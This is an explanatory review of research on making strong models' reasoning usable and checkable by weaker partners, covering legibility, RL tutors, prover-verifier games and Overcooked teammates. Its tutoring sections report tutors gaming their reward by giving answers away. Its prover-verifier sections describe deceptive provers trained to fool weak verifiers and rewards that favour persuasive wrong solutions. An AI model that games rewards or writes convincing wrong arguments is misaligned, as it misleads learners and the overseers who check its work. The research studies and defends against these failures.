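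Jiao and colleagues trained only four-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and only on competition problems, which have a single answer that a program can check. No replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The two models began with the same knowledge and habits, and training opened only a modest gap between them, so it is uncertain whether the loss in solo performance would stay so small for a model much further ahead of its partner. A much stronger model might be able to use methods that its partner could not continue from, and it would then have to either give up those methods or leave its partner unable to continue.

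Starting from the same model also makes the partner unusually easy to work with. The tandem-trained model already shared its partner's vocabulary, layout and usual mistakes. In team chess, engines that worked well with Maia failed with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength. Success with a former copy is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well with partners from another developer. In Davidson and colleagues' mazes, two weak models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini, scored about 0.3 together, less than either scored with a copy of itself.

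No person read any of the solutions as part of the experiment. The frozen partner is a poor substitute for a human reader because it can keep thousands of tokens of notation in context and has no trouble with a style it would have used itself. Jiao and colleagues propose training with partners that match particular levels of human skill, as the Maia models do in chess, but they consider this out of reach for now because there are no comparable models of how people at different levels reason and write.

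## Teachers rewarded for how well a student does

When a weaker model has to finish alone a solution that a strong model started, the result depends on how much of the strong model's work it can use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports this test on 12 open models whose training had mostly rewarded correct final answers.

### How far a weaker reader gets

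The researchers collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer openings of correct solutions, and had them answer after each one. A strong model's transfer utility is the readers' average accuracy over all these openings:

transfer utility = average over x of (share of answers right after x% of the reasoning)

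Suppose a reader gets 20% of its answers right after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 100% at the end. The average over these four points is 55%. If all the useful steps came at the very end, the average could be as low as 25%.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Rank for accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
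| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17. The published figure probably counts each model's results on each task separately. Kimi-K2-Thinking did well on both measures. High accuracy does not guarantee useful reasoning, but the evidence that it makes reasoning less useful is weak.

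Solution length correlates more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. Half of a long solution contains more text than half of a short one, and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for the smallest Gemma model. But the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length does not explain everything. The ranking also changed little when they left out openings that already contained the correct answer.

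On mathematics, models with higher transfer utility were also easier for weak models to check. The readers were all language models, so the ranking might differ for people.

### Explaining a known answer

Lee and colleagues reward a strong model when a smaller model succeeds with truncated reasoning, which is close to using transfer utility as a training signal. The strong model must still find the solution. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, researchers at Sakana AI remove this requirement. They give a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the question and a worked solution, and train it to write the reasoning that connects them. Students then learn to produce this reasoning from the question alone, so a step that makes sense only to someone who has seen the solution doesn't help them.

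The teacher's reward for an explanation has two terms:

reward = r_solution − λ × r_steps

r_solution = average of ln(p) + α × minimum of ln(p)

r_steps = average of D + α × maximum of D

In r_solution, p is the probability a frozen student model gives to each token of the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation. In r_steps, D is the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's at each point in the explanation. Only the teacher can see the solution, so D is large where the student would not have expected the step. The researchers set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

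With averages alone, the teacher could dilute the effect of a difficult step by writing a longer text. If the teacher gives a token a probability near 1 and the student gives it 1 in 1,000, D is about 7. In a 100-token explanation with no other disagreement, this token raises the average by 0.07. Padding the explanation to 1,000 tokens reduces that to 0.007 without making the step easier to follow. The maximum adds 0.07 whatever the length. Similarly, the minimum keeps one token that the student still considers very unlikely from being averaged out in a long solution.

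To test the reward, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter students on explanations of about 17,000 problems. They compared these with students trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They tested both groups on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which contain competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Source of the student's training text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
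|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Teacher without r_steps | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Teacher with averages only | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |

Without r_steps, the teacher copied the solution into its explanation, and students trained on these explanations did worse than the untrained model. Without the minimum and maximum, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and repeated themselves, though students still learned fairly well from them.

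The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is small. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, it amounts to a single problem. On a set of programming tasks, the student that learned from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better, at 36.1% against 34.6%. Still, it is remarkable that the teacher roughly matched a model almost 100 times its size.

There is also direct evidence that the reward measures teaching quality. The researchers had the teacher, before any reinforcement learning, write 16 explanations of each problem, and ranked them by reward. They trained one student on the top-ranked explanations, another on those ranked second, and so on. The students' results correlated with the ranks at 0.89.

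The explanations also worked for a larger student. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% after training on them, compared with 71.5% after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 53.2% before training. The teacher's advantage over its students was therefore access to the solutions rather than greater ability, so the method needs problems that someone has already solved. Both students came from the same Qwen family as the teacher, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations would help a model from another family.

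### Continuing from a student's unfinished work

These teachers always start from a question with no work written yet, but a student who needs help has usually written something already. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a 4-billion-parameter teacher could continue the partial solutions of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The teacher could not delete anything, so it had to notice any mistakes and correct them as it continued.

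| Teacher | Solving alone | Continuing the student's work |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Trained on the student's partial solutions | 60.2% | 56.7% |

Averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems, ordinary training raised the teacher's accuracy by 3.8 points when it worked alone but by only 0.5 when it continued the student's work. A teacher trained on partial solutions scored 1.4 points lower than the ordinarily trained teacher when working alone and about 2.5 points higher when continuing the student's work.

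In this training, the teacher was rewarded for getting its own final answer right, not for the student's success. Ma and colleagues then used each teacher to train the student. The student wrote solutions, and training made a token more probable if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable otherwise. The teacher also took over for short passages, at points where it would have stopped to reconsider and the student would not.

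The student reached 47.7% with the teacher trained on partial solutions and 45.4% with the ordinary one. The average difference across three training runs was about the same. The teacher trained on partial solutions also beat the ordinary one by 1.2 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter student whose work it had never seen. Practice at rescuing a student's work can therefore improve a teacher even if the student isn't measured during that practice.

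### Tutors that give the answer away

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor in conversations with a frozen 8-billion-parameter student. They used problems that the student solved at most 60% of the time by itself. After up to 16 messages, the student tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in view, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts. This reward is easy to measure, but the simplest way for the tutor to raise it is to state the answer.

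To discourage this, a language model judged each conversation on whether the tutor had given the solution away and whether it had been helpful. If any judgement went against the tutor, it lost a penalty λ:

reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

Suppose the student would succeed with probability p after honest tutoring, and always succeeds after hearing the answer. Giving the answer away then earns 1 − λ, which is more reward than honest tutoring earns on average whenever p is below 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, this includes every problem the student would have less than a 50% chance of solving after honest tutoring, and these are the problems where the student most needs teaching. At λ = 1 or above, giving the answer away never earns more than honest tutoring unless the judge misses it.

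| Tutor | Rise in the student's success, in points | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Raising the penalty from zero to λ = 0.5 prevented most giveaways, and the student lost only about 5 points. The tutor with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ = 1, so neighbouring rows probably differ partly by chance. At λ = 1, the tutor still gave away 18% of solutions, although it should have gained nothing by doing so. The judge used in training had probably missed some giveaways, since a different model judged the final tests. Tutors with low penalties also used shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to "2+3=?" and leaving the student to do the last sum.

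How much training hurt the tutor's own math depends on the test. A stricter version, in which any rejected conversation earned −1 however well the student did, lost 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH-500. Fine-tuning the same model on approved conversations, instead of using reinforcement learning, lowered its MATH-500 score by 9.4 points. But on the problem-solving part of MathTutorBench, a set of tests for tutors, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% at λ = 0.75 and to 83% at λ = 1.25, but only to 86% with no penalty. This suggests that learning to hold back answers hurt accuracy more than reinforcement learning itself did, although each figure comes from a single trained model.

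### Paying for the next problem

A tutor that states the answer has not helped the student with the next problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* therefore changes the test. After the conversation, the student attempts a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. It can reread its own messages, but a placeholder hides everything the tutor wrote. The tutor's reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

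gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

For example, a student that improves from 25% to 40% has a gain of 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. If the student gets worse, the reward is the difference without the division.

A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained with the new test alone still gave the solution away in 61% of conversations, for a gain of 0.23. Giving the solution away no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it did not lower it either, so nothing in training discouraged it. The student could also copy the tutor's method into its own messages, where the placeholder does not hide it. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor said something false or gave the solution away. The share of conversations with a solution given away fell to 31%, and the gain was 0.25.

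Giveaways no longer raise the gain, so the penalty does not have to be balanced against the student's success as λ does. The researchers used one setting for tutors of four sizes. They tested the effect of each part of the reward only once, at the smallest size, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The giveaway rates in the two tutoring studies are not comparable. The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave solutions away in 29% of conversations in the 2025 tests and 93% in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The later study also counts it as a giveaway when the tutor leaves the student only a trivial last step, and its conversations can be longer.

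Training the largest tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, improved the student's later success more than its immediate success. The student's gain on the problem they had discussed rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, while the gain on the new variant rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Testing only on the original problem would have missed most of the improvement. The tutor's own problem-solving accuracy did not change.

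The tutor's style changed too. After training, it asked the student to justify something in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, and explained something in 4%, down from 19%. It also stopped setting the student independent work. Such work helps over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one, so it never had time to help.

The reward is still for fairly immediate success. The student model is frozen, so it can "learn" only what it has written in the conversation, and it is tested right afterward. The measure also distinguishes poorly between good and bad tutors. Two tutors that gave away more than 80% of solutions still achieved gains of 0.13 and 0.14, so much of the improvement must come from the student's own attempts.

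Good teaching also requires an estimate of what the student does not know. The expert in the teaching bandit had this information, but a tutor has to infer it. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated learner that knew only some of the paths through a network of rewards. After seeing the learner's route, a language model could reveal one connection. Most models' choices were closest to those of an ideal teacher that infers from the route what the learner does not know. Asking people to mark the connections that the learner probably did not know improves their teaching on this task, but it did not reliably improve the models' teaching. Lacking a reason to provide what a student needs may therefore be a bigger problem for a tutor than working out what that is.

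Whether to reward the teacher for the student's present or later success depends on what the student will do next. Suppose stating the answer gives the student a 100% chance of success on the present problem and 40% on each later one, while honest tutoring gives 70% and 50%. Tutoring lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3 now and raises it by 0.1 on each later problem, so it is better if the student will face more than three later problems alone. Someone who needs an answer once is better off being told. A reward computed at the end of a single conversation contains no information about which case applies, so the designer has to decide.

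### Evidence from human students

Both reinforcement-trained tutors learned from simulated students, and neither study tested its tutor with people. A review of research on language-model tutors, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), found that many studies judge the quality of a tutor's teaching, but far fewer measure what people learn. Evidence is especially scarce on whether students can apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later. The existing human studies show that such tutors can improve learning, but the results depend on how the teaching is structured, how engaged the students are and how the researchers measure learning.

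One trial tested whether tutoring helped students beyond the problem they were working on. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 students in UK classrooms who received help from either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Expert tutors supervised every message LearnLM wrote. When students moved on to a different topic, they answered the first question correctly 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM and 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The estimate for human tutors has a margin of about 5 points either way, so LearnLM's advantage is uncertain, and the supervisors contributed to its result.

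In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulation, a version of LearnLM raised the student's success on the current problem by only 4.3 points, less than the untrained 7-billion-parameter tutor did. The versions and conditions differed, but a tutor that scores poorly on immediate success may still help people afterwards.

The largest trial among these studies used reinforcement learning to choose practice problems, not to change what the tutor said. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made an effort. Half of them worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot.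 It then simulated possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the highest predicted performance, and assigned the first problem in it. The algorithm therefore chose independent work to improve later performance, a kind of teaching that had been trained out of tutors rewarded for a single conversation.

At the end, students took a written exam without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The gain was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues found that these differences statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain. A frozen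 student model cannot reproduce this effect because it never gets bored or gives up.

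## Provers rewarded when a weak checker accepts correct answers

A tutoring student has to solve problems, but the weaker partner can instead have the easier job of judging whether someone else's solution is right. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors of 8,051 takes most people much longer. In a prover-verifier game, the strong agent (the prover) writes solutions and the weak partner (the verifier) scores them. The prover gets a higher reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, so the reward favors solutions that a weaker reader can check.

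### Why the prover must sometimes argue for a wrong answer

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with small neural networks and yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

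In one experiment, the verifier had to answer whether a small plus sign hidden in a grid of coloured squares was a particular colour. It could see only part of the grid, so the prover sent it a position to check. After training, the prover sent the plus sign's position when the answer was yes and the position of the most convincing other patch when the answer was no. In the second case, the verifier checked that patch and answered no.

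The researchers also trained a verifier with a purely cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer. They then froze both verifiers and trained the provers further to get a "yes" every time. The verifier from the game still rejected all the false claims, while the one trained with the cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper mostly calls this measure precision, but both verifiers accepted every true claim, so neither could have a precision of zero. The captions of the results tables also call it specificity, which fits.) Training with a prover that never lies doesn't reward a verifier for checking, so the verifier's approval carries no information once the prover is rewarded for getting a "yes" every time.

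The outcome also depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn from any pattern in its messages, including patterns that reveal which claims are false, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the prover does best by sending a real proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this second version are exactly the prover-verifier pairs in which the verifier is complete (the prover can get it to accept every true claim) and sound (no prover can get it to accept a false one).

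### The game with language models

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to the school math word problems of GSM8K, plus about 100,000 synthetic problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover was a single model, instructed to play either a helpful or a deceptive role. It aimed for a solution that the verifier would score highly, which had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the deceptive one.

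The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Training raises

ln σ(V(right) − V(wrong))

where V is the verifier's score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the verifier gives an 88% probability to the correct ranking. A second term keeps the scores centred on zero.

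For the prover, V′ is a solution's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is then

| | V′ above zero | V′ zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the role (right if helpful, wrong if deceptive) | V′ | −1 |
| Answer does not fit the role | −V′ | −1 |

In each round, the researchers first train a verifier on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then train a prover against that verifier and add its solutions to the mixture. Both models restart from their original versions every round, so only the data carries over. The next verifier therefore trains on solutions that fooled the previous one.

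The deceptive role is useful even though the helpful role already requires a correct answer. If the verifier saw only the prover's honest attempts, and the tidy ones were usually right, it could learn to score tidiness. The helpful prover would then get more reward for tidy writing, whether or not anyone could check the argument. A deceptive prover writes tidy wrong solutions until tidiness no longer predicts correctness. The verifier then has to find another difference between right and wrong solutions, and the helpful prover has to make that difference visible.

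This works only if the two roles write alike. The researchers tried a reward closer to their theory, which gave the verifier's score to any answer that fitted the role and a fixed penalty to all others. The roles quickly developed different styles, and even a very small classifier could tell which role had written a solution. A verifier could then do well in training by recognizing the role. With the reward in the table, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

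### What happened to the verifier and to human judges

Kirchner and colleagues measured how hard a verifier was to fool by training new provers to attack it and counting the training steps until they succeeded. The count generally rose over five rounds. From the second round on, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them for several rounds. In another test, the verifier had to pick the best solution from a set in which exactly half were correct, and it chose a correct one more often in later rounds.

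The results depended on the size of the gap between the two models. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was so weak that training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it, but say better-tuned settings might have helped.

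In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each and no scratch paper or calculator. The solutions came from the original prover, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a prover trained only for correct answers. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only solutions as on less optimized ones. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original prover's, and far more of them were correct.

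The prover trained with a small model and no people, but its skill carried over to human readers. The tandem-trained models and reinforcement-trained tutors were not tested for this transfer.

However, the comparison with correctness-only training may exaggerate the benefit. The prover trained only for correctness learned to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. The judges' 45-second limit penalizes length as well as obscurity. The researchers also excluded problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong. A more accurate prover gets more of the easy problems right every time, so the judges probably saw harder problems from it.

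There is weaker evidence that deceptive solutions also became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results.

### The legibility tax

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, uses "performance tax" for the performance a system loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. Kirchner and colleagues, who include Leike, call their own case a legibility tax. On their test, the prover trained in the game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). OpenAI says the game produced half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would put the original prover at about 40%.

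A loss of 20 points is much larger than the 0.7 points by which turn-taking lowered the solo performance of Jiao and colleagues' model. The size of the loss also depends on when the researchers stopped the correctness-only run. They acknowledge that they could have chosen an earlier version of that prover, less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled way to pick one.

### A separate translator

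Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find answers and another to turn its work into something readable. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator reads the solver's work and writes a proof that must end in the solver's answer. The translator also has a deceptive role, in which it is given the true answer as well and writes a convincing proof of a different one. A verifier scores proofs from both roles and learns to separate right answers from wrong ones.

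The original definition of checkability required the prover to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee drop this condition, since a model can give checkable proofs on some problems and wrong answers on others. Their theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits first and the translator responds as well as it can. The players are in equilibrium exactly when three things hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
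- The verifier accepts the translator's proof whenever that answer is right.
- The verifier rejects every proof of a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this point. Even at an equilibrium, the proofs may not be readable if the verifier is strong enough to solve the problem itself, because it could then ignore the steps and compare final answers.

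Another difficulty is that Kirchner and colleagues' version of the theorem assumes provers that always give the same output for the same problem, which language models do not. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game may no longer correspond to valid proofs once the restrictions on the players are relaxed. They also note that a prover can prove less when it can send only one message. In theory, a verifier that can ask several rounds of questions can check a much wider class of claims.

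Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier. They tested on 1,024 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed. Keeping the answer is easy, because the translator's instructions include it and the translator only has to copy it. Whether the proofs became easier to check is a harder question.

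The deceptive translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become more robust. Proofs generally became shorter and better structured. But the evidence is limited, because Kim and Lee did not test human readers or report how often the final verifier accepts wrong answers.

One of the paper's examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's proof lists the 42 books, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The deceptive translator's proof contains the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Every calculation in both proofs is correct, but neither includes the one step a reader needs to see which answer is right. This is a single example, but the paper presents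 it as an improvement.

The translator also has to produce proofs for the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the test answers. The theorem addresses this by requiring the verifier to reject those proofs. A person reading them without a reliable verifier would see well-organized arguments for wrong answers.

The training reward does little to prevent this. When the solver is wrong, a faithful proof loses 2 points if its score is below average. If its score is above average, it loses v′ points, where v′ is the number of standard deviations above the average. The average covers only four proofs, so v′ can never exceed about 1.7, and a persuasive proof of a wrong answer always loses less than an unpersuasive one.

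### The objective or the recipe

At the equilibrium in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, the helpful prover is right on every problem and the verifier accepts every solution it gives, so the theory gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy. A conflict between being correct and being easy to check also seems unlikely in school arithmetic, because any correct answer has a short solution that most adults can follow. The loss probably comes from how the researchers trained the prover, which could have lowered accuracy in several ways.

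In the helpful role, a correct solution with a below-average score receives a reward of −1, while a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average receives −0.5. So the prover can get a higher reward for a persuasive wrong answer than for an unpersuasive correct one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because putting persuasiveness ahead of correctness made training work better.

Another possible cause is that one model plays both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers think practice at writing wrong solutions may have affected its helpful answers.

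Kim and Lee suggest a third explanation. In the ordinary game, the prover starts writing its proof immediately, so it has to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. A false start or a repeated calculation may help it reach the answer, but can also lower the score the verifier gives. The translator doesn't face this conflict because it begins with the solver's finished work. Kim and Lee propose, but did not test, letting the ordinary prover reason before it writes the proof. If a single model trained this way on the joint reward matched the solver's 57%, that would be strong evidence that the joint objective isn't the problem. Without that experiment, their results cannot separate the effect of splitting the objective from the effect of extra room to reason.

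Kim and Lee's figure for the ordinary game may also overstate the tax. Their prover gained 12.7 points over the untrained model, about a quarter of the solver's gain, whereas OpenAI's prover gained about half as much as a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a different loss for the verifier, and they stopped after four rounds because the deceptive prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. Their trained prover's score of 22.3% also looks weak, since West and colleagues measured 24% for the same chat model on ordinary GSM8K problems without further training, although the test sets and prompts differ.

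Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, give more direct evidence that one model can learn both things at once. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic and calculation puzzles. When they rewarded only correct answers, its reasoning became harder to verify on 17 of 40 tasks. They then added a second reward, given when a checker, GPT-4o-mini, reached the same answer from the reasoning whether or not it also saw the question. A program first removed the answer from the reasoning so that the checker could not copy it.

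Weighting the two rewards equally made the reasoning much easier to verify and kept accuracy level with correctness-only training. The model could have cheated by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed such repetitions.

This is an easier test than a prover-verifier game because the checker is a strong model and no model plays a deceptive role. The added reward also depends only on whether the reasoning points to one answer, not on whether that answer is right. Still, together with the turn-taking results, it shows that a reward for being understood does not have to lower performance by 20 points, though the loss may not always be small.

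Some correct answers may have no proof that a weak verifier can follow, and such cases should become more common as problems get harder. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a test in which experts graded AI proofs of ten research-level problems separately for correctness and exposition. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine of the ten for correctness, allowing for minor errors, but received full marks for exposition on only four. (Nine of the survey's authors helped to build one of the systems tested.) The test did not compare ways of training, so it cannot show whether training for clearer proofs would have reduced the number of correct ones. Both prover-verifier experiments used problems no harder than grade-school level, so they cannot show this either.

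## Cooperative video games with human teammates

Both players in a cooperative video game act at once, whereas a verifier reads a proof only after the prover has finished it. Either player can therefore block the other, repeat the other's work or do all the work. Much of the research on AI teammates for people uses a simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version.

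Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, transfer the soup to a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work.

The researchers designed five kitchens, two of which matter most here. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything a soup requires, so they have to pass things to each other. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone by carrying onions around a central counter, but passing them across the counter is faster.

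### Why practice with copies did not prepare agents for people

In 2019, the standard way to train an agent for a two-player game was self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had worked very well in competitive games such as Go. An agent trained this way plays as though its opponent were as good as itself, and if a human opponent is worse, the agent only does better. But in a game with a shared score, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the agent's plan. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent aims for a reward of 8 that requires the right reply from its partner. If the partner makes the other reply, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

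Self-play agents also settled on arbitrary habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots. If the person filled the other one, the agent stood waiting for a soup from its usual pot.

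To train a better partner, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then froze the network and trained an agent to score as highly as possible when playing with it. In a test with 60 people, the agent did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

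### Partners of varied skill, taste and difficulty

Recording people is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) replaced the recordings with a varied group of simulated partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained several self-play agents separately and saved copies of each at different stages of training. Agents from separate runs had different habits, and the early copies played clumsily. A new agent then learned the best response to the whole group. It scored significantly higher with people than self-play agents or agents trained with a human model did, and people strongly preferred it.

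These simulated partners are all trained to score points, though. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish but a person may prefer to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoils that person's tomato soup because none of its practice partners ever tried to make one. According to *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), the 2023 paper addresses this by giving the simulated partners hidden preferences.

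A large group of partners can still waste training time on those the agent already handles well. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) have a second program, the adversary, look for partners that cause difficulty. If the adversary simply minimized the team's score, it would choose useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. Their method, GOAT, has it maximize regret instead:

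regret = score of the partner with its own copy − score of the partner with the agent

A partner that never moves scores nothing with a copy of itself, so choosing it gives the adversary no reward. A partner that scores 120 with a copy of itself but only 60 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent is missing something it could learn. The adversary can only choose partners from a frozen generator trained on games between cooperative agents, so it also cannot create saboteurs.

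Forty people tested GOAT in two kitchens. In the harder one, where players can cook with either onions or tomatoes, it scored 38% more than the previous best method. In the other, Counter Circuit, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, possibly because both were already close to the maximum.

### Partners who adapt in return

The practice partners in these methods are frozen, but a person adapts to how the agent plays. Training two adaptive agents together would give them practice with this, but they tend to develop private signals. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *NestRL*, using a kitchen with three possible recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. Agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partner but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other runs. They often failed even when both had learned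 to make the same recipe.

Their alternative is to train in levels and freeze each level before starting the next. Level 0 is a set of hand-designed partners that each stick to one recipe. Level 1 agents train with these and learn to wait until the partner's choice becomes clear, then follow it. The final agent trains with a group of frozen level 1 agents. If it also waited, nothing would happen, so it learns to lead. In tests with new level 1 partners, it committed to a recipe first in 79.6% of episodes, and when it led, the partner followed 84% of the time. The expert in Stone and colleagues' matrix games has a similar role, leading a best-response teammate, but it calculates its plan from a known rule for the teammate's behaviour.

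When some partners could make only certain recipes, the final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the partner's response. This worked less well than leading. When the first ingredient was wrong for the partner, the agent switched in 61% of episodes, and only 21% of those ended in success.

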